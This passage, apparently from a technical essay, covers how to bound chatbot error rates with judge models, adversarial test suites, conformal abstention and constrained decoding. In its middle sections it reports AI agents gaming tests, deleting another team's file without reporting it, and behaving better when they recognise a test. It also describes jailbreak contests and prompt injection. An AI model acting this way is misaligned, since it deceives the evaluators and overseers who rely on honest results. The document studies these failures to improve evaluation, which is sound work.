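Developers who use two judges should report how often the judges agree, but raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Two judges who each flag a random 1% of outputs will agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Im's annotators had a raw agreement of 74.2% on policy compliance but a kappa of only 0.31. With that study's 120 outputs, the margin of error for a raw agreement of 75% is about 8 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 would take about 290 outputs.

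The number of errors that each judge finds alone is more informative than how often the judges agree. If their misses are independent, the share of the second judge's confirmed errors that the first also flagged is an estimate of the first judge's sensitivity. Measuring a sensitivity near 0.85 to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 such errors. At an error rate of 1%, both judges would have to read at least 20,000 outputs to find that many. If neither judge flags anything, they agree perfectly, but the sensitivity of both remains unknown.

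### Correcting the estimate

When the judge does flag some outputs, the staff can solve the equation for the flagged share to find the error rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, also used for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in $s$ and $f$. In one example, where the judge flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, people must label about 200 answers to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of ten wrong and ten correct answers to decide how many more of each to label.

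The correction does not help when the judge flags nothing. The corrected estimate is then zero if $f$ is zero and negative if $f$ is positive, whatever the sensitivity. The correction also needs many labels when errors are rare. Suppose $s$ is 0.85 and $f$ is 1%. To estimate a very low error rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 54,000 correct answers just to measure $f$ precisely enough. A human audit needs only 2,995 labeled answers for an upper bound of 0.1%.

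Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. For a judge that is right about 95% of both wrong and correct answers, the error rate must be between about 6% and 94%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak judge makes the corrected estimate less precise, because the difference between its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, $s - f$, is small. With a sensitivity of 0.10 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a change of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 20 points.

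*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pass-or-fail test instead of an estimate. A system passes the test for an error rate below a limit $\alpha$ if the share of outputs the judge flags is lower than $f + (s-f)\alpha$ by a margin that covers the uncertainty about the judge. For a limit of 1% and the judge with $s = 0.85$ and $f = 1\%$, this threshold is 1.84% before the margin. If the judge checks 10,000 outputs and people have labelled 100 wrong and 100 correct ones, the margin lowers the threshold to about 0.2%. A perfect system would then fail, because the judge flags 1% of correct outputs by mistake. With about 400 labelled correct outputs, a perfect system would pass roughly half the time.

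The formula for the margin fails if the judge makes no mistakes on the labelled outputs, because it then gives the judge an error rate of zero with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one success and one failure to each count when they calculate their interval.

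## Held-out adversarial test suites

Even a judge that misses nothing can flag only the errors that the test questions provoke. A tester who samples 500 typical questions will probably miss the refund bot's gift card fault, but one who tries to make the bot fail might find it in an afternoon. An adversarial test suite is a set of inputs chosen to cause errors. The suite is held out if the developer has not seen the inputs and so could not have trained or tuned the model on them.

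### How testers build a suite

The testers and the shop first agree on a claim and the inputs it covers. The claim might be that version 12 of the bot never misstates the 30-day rule when it replies to an English message of up to 200 words.

A test suite cannot give a clear count of violations if the rule it tests is vague. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test that told OpenAI's Astra to play chess so that testers could measure "your ability", and that left a chess engine within its reach. Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. Minh Hoang then added a file that defined the model's own ability as what it could work out by its own thinking. Astra read the file and did not use the engine in any of 5 further games. Five games is a small sample, but the change is so large that the original wording probably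 did not make clear whether using the engine was allowed. The first 20 games could therefore count as 20 violations or none, depending on how one reads that wording.

People who do not work for the developer then search for inputs that break the rule, because the developer's own staff have probably fixed the failures they could think of. The searchers set limits on time and messages in advance, for example four people for 40 hours each and at most 5,000 messages to the bot.

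Held-out adversarial test suites should include many kinds of input, because it is hard to guess where a model will fail. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about artworks and research papers that do not exist and others about real but little-known ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented works but tended to make things up about the obscure real ones, so a suite built only from invented works would have missed many of the fabrications.

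Testers also need to have the bot answer each item several times. If the bot has a 1 in 10 chance of error each time it answers an item, one answer will reveal the fault 10% of the time, ten answers 65% of the time, and 29 answers 95% of the time.

Asking each question several times also guards against false progress. Suppose a bot has a 1% chance of error on every one of 10,000 questions. Asking each question once produces about 100 errors. If the testers build a suite from the questions the bot got wrong and ask them again, they will see about one error, and the bot will seem to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

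At the end, the testers publish the budget and every confirmed error, including those the developer has since fixed. A published test item is no longer secret, so the testers have to replace it with a new one.

### Why the share of failures is not an error rate

Suppose the bot fails every question that mentions a gift card and no others, and its error rate in use is 0.02%. If 100 of the 200 questions in a suite mention a gift card, it fails 50% of the suite. If only ten do, it fails 5%, and if none do, it fails none. The testers' choice of questions determines the failure rate, which would match the error rate in use only if customers' questions happened to be equally hard for the bot on average.

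In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well adversarial prompts predict a model's behaviour in use. They compared OpenAI's sets of "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, with a method that takes a random sample of recent conversations with an old model and has the new model write the next reply.

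The comparison covered 13 cases in which the rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 cases, about as many as guessing would, while the replayed conversations did so in 12. Replaying also produced some large errors. For GPT-5.4, one misbehaviour, in which the model needlessly uses web search as a calculator, was 21 times more common in use than replaying had predicted.

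Adversarial scores may still rank models correctly. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared two rankings of 11 models from several companies. One was based on ordinary conversations in a public dataset, and the other on conversations that Petri, an Anthropic tool, generated to expose serious misbehaviour. The rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as hallucination and excessive compliance. In that case, the agreement would be little evidence of how the models compare on the rare and serious failures that Petri is meant to find.

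### What a pass depends on

A pass shows only that this particular search, at this size, found nothing. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes an unusually large contest. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models to try to make them break their safety rules. They succeeded 157,308 times, but all of those successes came from 1,179 people, so a tester chosen at random from the group would most likely have found nothing.

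Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model in the contest, succeeded on 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, there would be about a 74% chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts, and about a 5% chance in 1,000. A vendor that reports "no successful attacks" without giving the number of attempts and some account of who made them therefore omits most of the information needed to judge the result.

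People in such a contest can adjust each message to the model's last reply. A fixed suite gives every system the same items, so it cannot follow up a near miss. Studies since 2025 have found that defences with near-zero failures on fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them. A clean result on a fixed suite gives little support to a claim that covers determined attackers.

### How secrecy wears out

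A developer whose system fails a suite will usually change the system and resubmit it. If the items stay secret, the suite can remain a valid test for a surprising number of submissions.

Suppose a program writes tricky refund questions, and testers draw $n$ of them at random. A system passes if it answers all $n$ correctly. The testers tell the developer only whether the system passed, and the developer stops at the first pass. A developer who submits a tenth version has therefore heard "fail" nine times and learned nothing else about the questions, so the developer could have written all ten versions before the first test.

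The correction is therefore the same as for a developer who picks the best of several versions: each of the $k$ versions may use only $1/k$ of the permitted 5% risk. A version with error rate $p$ passes with probability at most $e^{-pn}$, and setting this equal to $0.05/k$ gives the 95% upper bound for a version that passes:

$$p = \frac{\ln k + \ln 20}{n}.$$

With 1,000 items, the bounds are as follows:

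| Submissions allowed ($k$) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.53% |
| 100 | 0.76% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% |

Allowing ten submissions less than doubles the bound, because the bound depends on $k$ only through its logarithm. The testers must either fix the maximum $k$ in advance or allot a share $1/(k(k+1))$ of the permitted 5% risk to submission $k$. With the second method, a pass on the tenth submission gives a bound of 0.77%. In every case, the bound covers only questions from the program that wrote the items. A suite of items that people found by searching has no such bound, because those items are not a random sample.

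The protection weakens quickly if the testers disclose more, such as the number of failed items each time. The tenth version can then depend on nine scores, each with up to 1,000 possible values, so the developer could arrive at any of about $10^{27}$ versions. Replacing $k$ with that number raises the bound to about 6.5%. This is a worst case, since few developers could extract so much information from a score.

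If the testers disclose which questions the bot failed, the protection disappears. A bot with a 1% error rate fails about 10 of the 1,000 questions. The developer can store the correct answers to those ten, and the bot will pass the next time, provided it always gives the same answer to the same question. It still errs on 1% of new questions. A developer who honestly retrains the bot may lower that rate, but testers can't distinguish the two cases from the pass alone.

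### Test items in training data and on the web

Items can also leak without anyone deciding to disclose them. A test that runs on the developer's servers sends every question there, and the developer may later train on its logs. Researchers also quote items in papers, which end up in the next model's training data. A model that has memorised an item can answer it correctly but fail on a slightly different one. Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason. Testers can check for leaks by writing new items of the same kind. A much higher failure rate on the new items suggests that the old ones have leaked.

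A system with web access can find leaked answers during the test even if it never trained on them. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the situation the test is meant to imitate. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an extreme case on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Some of its answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and a code-sharing site. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 also worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

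Such shortcuts can account for a large part of a score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's files. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% but did not eliminate it, so keeping the answers off the web is a better safeguard.

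### HalluHard

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, shows how much difficult questions can reveal about models that do well on easier ones. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. After each opening question, a language model plays the user and asks two follow-ups. Outside programming, the judge checks up to five claims per reply in 100 conversations per subject, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. A claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, the judge marks a whole reply as a hallucination if it invents a software package or function.

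The average hallucination rates of the two systems tested both with and without web search were:

| System | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The 30.2% was the best result of any system in the study. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so these figures do not describe the current state of the art. The averages also combine rates per claim in three subjects with rates per reply in the fourth. Although web search helped on average, the rate for Opus 4.5 in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with it.

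On an older test called LongFact, OpenAI's GPT-5 family reached hallucination rates of around 1% without web search. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 64.8%. These results don't conflict, because the tests measure different things. LongFact's questions cover topics well documented on the web, whereas half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and HalluHard also requires each claim to match its cited source. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure, but neither is the rate its customers would see.

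HalluHard is only partly a held-out test. It takes about 200 of its legal questions from an earlier study, so a developer could have trained on them. The follow-up questions are harder to prepare for because they depend on the model's own replies.

### Gray Swan's test of cheating

The items in Gray Swan's tracker are secret. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores it or by crossing a boundary it should respect. As Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

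The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored lowest, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. No model scored zero, so if Gray Swan's judgments are right, the results refute any claim that one of these models never cheats on tasks of this kind.

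The differences between the best models are less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even a score of zero would have proved little, because 25 clean scenarios, counting one run per scenario, give an upper bound of 11%. That bound holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of the tasks people give to agents, and these were not, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them to expose cheating.

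A model that scores well on one kind of violation can do poorly on another. Google's newest models did worse on cheating than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best, but were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

### Models that recognise a test

Keeping test items secret does not help if the model can tell that they are test items and behaves differently as a result. Models often write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, but they may notice more often than they write it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic therefore also examined the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the model's system card, which reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test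 and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was placed in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days, on a single environment, and calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test even without the extra line, so 34% may be too low an estimate for real use.

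There is also evidence that awareness of a test causes better behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the system card of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed parts of the model's internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, the model was less likely to mention that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether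 the objective they were given was correct. The gap was widest for the models that most often misstated the test's objective. A model that interprets a test as being about finishing the task by any means, for instance, might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

For a clean result, only better behaviour in tests is a problem. If a model behaves worse in tests than in use, a test without errors is stronger evidence than it seems. Suppose, however, that a model recognises a share $w$ of the test items and never errs on those. Only the other $n(1-w)$ items test its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound rises from about $3/n$ to

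$$\frac{3}{n(1-w)}.$$

With 1,000 clean items and $w = 0.43$, the bound is 0.53% instead of 0.30%. With $w = 0.99$, it is 30%, and if the model recognises every item, the test gives no bound on its behaviour in use. Testers rarely know $w$. An estimate based on the model's written reasoning is likely to be too low, which would make the calculated bound too low as well.

Models are less likely to recognise a test when its items are more realistic. Williams and colleagues found that models recognised a test far less often in replayed conversations than in traditional safety tests, and about as rarely as in real use. Replay works less well for agents, because it must also imitate the files, websites and other tools that the agent uses. Replaying typical conversations also loses the main advantage of an adversarial suite, because they contain few of the rare, difficult cases that such a suite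 collects.

### The case for fixed suites

Developers still have good reason to use fixed suites, which are cheap to rerun once built. In HalluHard, the web searches for judging ten replies cost about 11 cents, plus the cost of the judge model. Gray Swan (2025) paid $171,800 in prizes for a month-long contest against 22 models, and a developer would have to hold another contest to get the same evidence about its next model.

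Fixed suites also make comparisons fair, because two versions of the bot answer the same questions and neither can do better by getting easier ones. With live attackers, a lower failure rate could mean a safer bot or a less skilful group of attackers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of such tests. A fixed suite can support this relative claim much better than it can support a claim of zero errors.

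Anyone who holds the items can repeat the test after each update to see whether an old fault has returned. OpenAI built adversarial tests from failures it had observed in a long-running model whose internal use it had paused. It reports that improving results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. OpenAI also added monitoring and other safeguards at the same time, so the tests may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that a suite predicts behaviour in use better when its items come from real failures in realistic tasks.

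OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) uses fixed tests for known risks and supplements them with monitoring and adversarial auditing. The shop could similarly run the old suite after every update to check that the bot still handles gift cards, and pay outsiders for a new search before it advertises zero errors again.

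## Setting an abstention threshold for a chosen error rate

If outsiders keep finding errors, the shop can have the bot withhold its lowest-confidence answers and pass those questions to staff. In some domains even an abstaining system cannot be both error-free and complete, but the shop may accept a small stated error rate, such as 1%. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for choosing how much to withhold to meet such a target. The original form returns a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Versions for chatbots return a single answer and withhold all or part of it when its confidence score is too low.

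### From calibration answers to a threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted the method to long answers that mix true and false claims. Their procedure, conformal factuality, has six steps:

1. Collect $n$ calibration questions like those that users ask, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into single claims and give each claim a confidence score. One of their scores counts how often a claim recurs when the model answers the same question five more times.
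3. Have people label each claim as true or false.
4. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose the bot says "you have 30 days", with a score of 0.9, and "we refund gift cards in cash", with a score of 0.4. If only the second claim is false, the threshold must be just above 0.4.
5. Choose the error level $\alpha$, sort the $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest, and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
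6. For each new question, remove the claims that score below this threshold and combine the rest into an answer.

The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, though nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, this threshold is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in a joint ranking. Therefore

$$P(\text{no false claim remains}) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

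The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, but the method would then have to remove far more true claims along with the false ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the procedure on GPT-4, now an old model, and hand-labelled its answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. About a quarter of its short biographies contained no false claim. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. In the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, it removed his birth date and award nominations but kept the descriptions of his newspaper, books and teaching. On questions from Google searches, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claim by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

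An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so the guarantee does not limit how much the method removes. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) adds that a filtered answer may be of little use if its claims depend on each other. For example, a calculation may be of little use if the method removes one of its steps.

### The smallest usable error level

Step 5 works only if position $k$ exists. There are $n$ thresholds, so $k$ can be at most $n$, which requires

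$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 999 calibration questions, the smallest usable $\alpha$ is 1/1,000:

| Chosen $\alpha$ | Position $k$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 50th highest |
| 1% | 990 | 10th highest |
| 0.1% | 999 | highest |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | none, so withhold everything |
| 0 | 1,000 | none, so withhold everything |

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the standard method in a form that explicitly covers the last two rows. It adds an imaginary calibration example with an infinite score and a weight of $1/(n+1)$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than that weight, the threshold is infinite and no claim can pass it.

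Adding calibration questions lowers the limit, but never to zero. With 9,999 questions the limit is 0.01%, and at $\alpha = 0$ the position is always $n+1$. This holds even if every calibration answer is entirely correct, because the next answer might not be.

Confident errors further raise the smallest usable $\alpha$. Suppose 5 of the 999 calibration answers contain a false claim with the highest possible score. Removing those claims would require withholding everything, so the five highest thresholds are useless and the smallest usable $\alpha$ is 0.6%. Scores based on repeated answers are prone to this problem because post-trained models often repeat their confident errors.

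### Errors per question and errors per answer

Conformal factuality limits the share of questions that receive a false claim, counting those with an empty answer in the total. If the bot answers 60% of questions, a 1% limit allows errors in 1.7% of the answers customers receive. If it answers only 5%, the same limit allows errors in 20% of them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the error rate among the answers given is more useful to know, since anyone can see whether a system answered. Their method, tested on small open models, averaged 75% correct answers across six datasets.

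Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the error rate among the answers given. Their score measures how much ten answers to the same question differ in meaning. For each possible threshold on this score, they count the calibration answers it would keep and the errors among them, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate. They choose the threshold that keeps the most answers among those whose bound is within the limit.

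They tested seven older open models on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and repeated the calibration on 100 random splits of the data. These are the results for four of the models with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

| Model | Error rate without abstention | Coverage at a 10% limit | Coverage at a 5% limit | Splits with no usable threshold at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 52% | 24% | 34 |
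| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 83% | 39% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 94% | 72% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 62% | 0 |

Halving the permitted error rate reduced coverage by between 22 and 44 percentage points. Qwen2.5-14B made fewer errors than Llama-3.1-8B without abstention but answered fewer questions at the 5% limit, probably because its scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The correctness labels are approximate, since an answer counted as correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer.

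Dong and Shinnou tested no error limit below 5%. To certify an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, they would need at least 299 kept calibration answers without an error, which takes about 500 calibration questions at 60% coverage. No threshold can certify an error rate of zero, because the upper bound on the error rate is always above zero.

Their results also show that thresholds that barely pass can exceed the chosen error rate. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the model Vicuna-13B had no usable threshold for a 5% error limit in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, its error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%, above the limit. The theorem permits this because it counts a split with no threshold as a success. When few splits yield a threshold, those that do tend to have unusually easy calibration questions. The experiments also allowed each candidate threshold the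 full permitted risk of a wrong bound, whereas the proof divides that risk among the candidates.

### What the guarantee averages over

The probability in the conformal guarantee is taken over the random draw of both the calibration questions and the new question. Calibrating once gives a single threshold, whose error rate may be above or below the average. With $n = 999$, $\alpha = 0.1\%$ and no ties among the calibration thresholds, there is a 37% chance that the error rate at the chosen threshold is above 0.1% and, consistent with the rule of three, a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%.

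Mohri and Hashimoto observed this variation when they split each set of 50 answers in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average result was close to the target, but the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points, partly because each test half had only 25 answers.

The guarantee also averages over users. Suppose the bot answers 1,000 questions, 40 of them in Spanish, and gets 8 of the Spanish questions and 2 of the others wrong. Its overall error rate is 1%, but the rate is 20% for customers who write in Spanish and about 0.2% for everyone else. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes the same pattern for easy and hard questions, where an average guarantee can protect easy ones more than necessary and hard ones too little.

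*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) cites proofs from 2012 and 2013 that the guarantee cannot hold for every single question without assumptions about the distribution of the data. It is possible to calibrate separately for groups chosen in advance, but each group needs enough questions of its own. For $\alpha = 1\%$, the shop needs at least 99 calibration questions in Spanish. If it samples at random from all customers, it has to collect about 2,475 questions to get them.

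In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for groups defined by features such as subject and difficulty, and split the permitted risk of a wrong bound among the groups. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, two of their three small open models stayed within the error limit in all 500 trials, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. Salem and colleagues note that zero violations in 500 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%, and they do not present the result as a certified zero. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, the same two models either abstained on everything or still had excess errors in the worst group.

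### When the inputs shift

If the share of questions in Spanish doubles from 4% to 8%, the bot's overall error rate rises from 1% to about 1.8%. Salem and colleagues found that with a single threshold, a moderate change in the mix of groups pushed the error rate above the limit in up to 47% of trials.

Lin and colleagues studied larger shifts by calibrating on one academic subject and testing on another. They used 16 older open models and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For each multiple-choice question, the method returned a set of options that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. Every model fell well short of 90% on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new ones reduced the shortfall but made the sets larger. This correction requires a batch of the new questions, though not their answers,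 so the shop could apply it only after customers had begun to ask them.

Changing the model can have the same effect as changing the questions. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the filter for a small open model on labelled claims that GPT-4 had written. The share of answers without a false claim then sometimes fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. A shop that replaces the model in its bot must therefore recalibrate, even if its customers ask the same questions.

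When Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, the share of answers without a false claim dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought that share back to the target but left many more answers empty. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of answers that still contain at least one claim and the share that are entirely correct.

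### Chance-constrained inference

A guarantee for a single question becomes possible if the system can answer that question many times and have each answer checked. Mohandas calls this approach chance-constrained inference. For every question $x$, it requires that

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{the system returns an answer to } x) \;\le\; \epsilon(x),$$

where $\epsilon(x)$ is the permitted error rate for that question. The system samples answers one at a time, and a program called a verifier labels each as valid or invalid. After $n$ answers with an observed error rate of $\hat R_n$, the system calculates the margin

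$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\left(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\right)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted risk of a wrong decision. There are three possible outcomes:

- If $\hat R_n + r_n \le \epsilon(x)$, the question is feasible. The system generates one more answer and returns it.
- If $\hat R_n - r_n > \epsilon(x)$, the question is infeasible and the system abstains.
- Otherwise it samples another answer. If it reaches a maximum number without a decision, it abstains.

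Mohandas uses a wider margin that is meant to hold for all $n$ at once, so that the system can check after every answer and stop at a convenient moment. An ordinary confidence bound would not be valid if used this way.

The experiments used Llama-3.3-70B with a permitted error rate of 40%, $\delta = 5\%$ and at most 40 answers per question. The system accepted all the easy factual questions, half of the medium ones, and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. It took an average of 9.3 answers to accept an easy question and 6.1 to reject a hard one. Both averages are too low for the published formula, which needs at least 17 answers to certify a limit of 40%, even if every answer is valid, and at least 7 to reject a question.

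Mohandas also reports an error rate of 0.00 among the returned answers and attributes it to the method's construction. But this construction permits an error rate of 40%, so the zero is only an observed result, and the paper does not state how many questions it used.

Certifying a stricter limit of 1% with this formula takes about 32,300 error-free answers to each question before the customer receives a reply. With a limit of zero, the system could never accept a question, because the margin is always positive.

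The guarantee also assumes that repeated answers are independent and that the verifier is accurate. Shared caches or a very low temperature can make answers depend on each other, and a verifier that misses errors can make an infeasible question look feasible. If the verifier is reliable, it would be simpler to check the answer the customer is about to receive, which Mohandas's procedure returns unchecked.

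### A 1% guarantee compared with an unexplained zero

Suppose a vendor guarantees a shop that its bot will have an error rate of at most 1% among the answers it gives, at 60% coverage. Of 1,000 questions, the bot answers about 600 and gets at most 6 wrong on average, and staff handle the other 400. If each question staff handle costs $5 and each wrong answer costs the shop $100, the average total is at most about $2,600. If another vendor claims zero errors without stating the coverage, the shop can't calculate this total, because it doesn't know how many questions staff would have to handle.

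The shop can't calculate a total cost for the second bot. Even if the claim is true, staff may have to handle anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 questions, at a cost of up to $5,000. The first bot could cost as little as $2,000 if it makes no errors, so the second is certain to be cheaper only if it answers more than 600 questions.

When coverage is low, a 0% error rate can also be based on very few answers. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each reached 0% while abstaining on 82% of the 50 questions. Nearly all of those abstentions were correct, since 40 of the questions called for one. But each model gave only 9 answers, and 9 answers without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 28% among the answers a user receives.

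## Systems built so that certain errors cannot be output

A confidence threshold lets some errors through because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A vendor who wants an error rate of exactly zero can replace the confidence score with a condition that an ordinary program can check, such as whether a sentence appears word for word in the shop's refund policy. The model can still generate anything, but the program releases only output that meets the condition.

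If the program is correct and nothing bypasses it, the system cannot release an output that breaks the condition for any input, including inputs that no tester tried and inputs that an attacker wrote. Establishing this guarantee doesn't require sampling questions. The guarantee still holds if the model is replaced, because it doesn't depend on how often the model errs. The impossibility theorems don't rule it out, because a program can easily check a condition such as whether two texts match.

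The guarantee covers only the condition the system enforces, which is nearly always narrower than correctness. The system must also abstain when the model produces no acceptable output, so even a guaranteed violation rate of zero means little unless it is reported with coverage, the share of inputs the system answers.

### A fixed set of permitted outputs

A shop could restrict its bot to three labels: "refund", "no refund" and "ask staff". A program then shows the customer a sentence that staff wrote for that label, so the bot cannot give the customer a refund rule it invented.

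Developers can enforce such a list while the model is writing. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one according to its probability. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how to restrict that choice. Software converts the developer's schema, a description of the permitted format, into a grammar. After each token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. On a set of test cases, this step raised the rate at which OpenAI's model at the time matched the schema from 93% to 100%.

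The guarantee has exceptions. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, the output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit. The shop's program must treat both cases as abstentions.

A model that can only output labels from a fixed list may still choose the wrong one, such as "refund" for a customer who returns goods after 45 days. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small open models on 14 tasks with a required format. The models produced a valid format on 11 to 14 of the tasks without the restriction, and on all 14 with it. The restriction sometimes corrected the content too. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, but gave the right numbers when they were required to write numbers.

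Other mistakes remained. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model only ever ran the search. Its output was still valid because the schema required only one action. Another model did both and got a perfect score, even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the same gap in tool calls, the structured commands with which a model uses other software. For two models that already formatted every call validly, the restriction changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points. For a third, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5.

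A badly chosen list can even cause errors. If the shop left out "ask staff", the bot would have to answer "refund" or "no refund" to questions that the shop's policy doesn't settle.

### Quotations copied by a program

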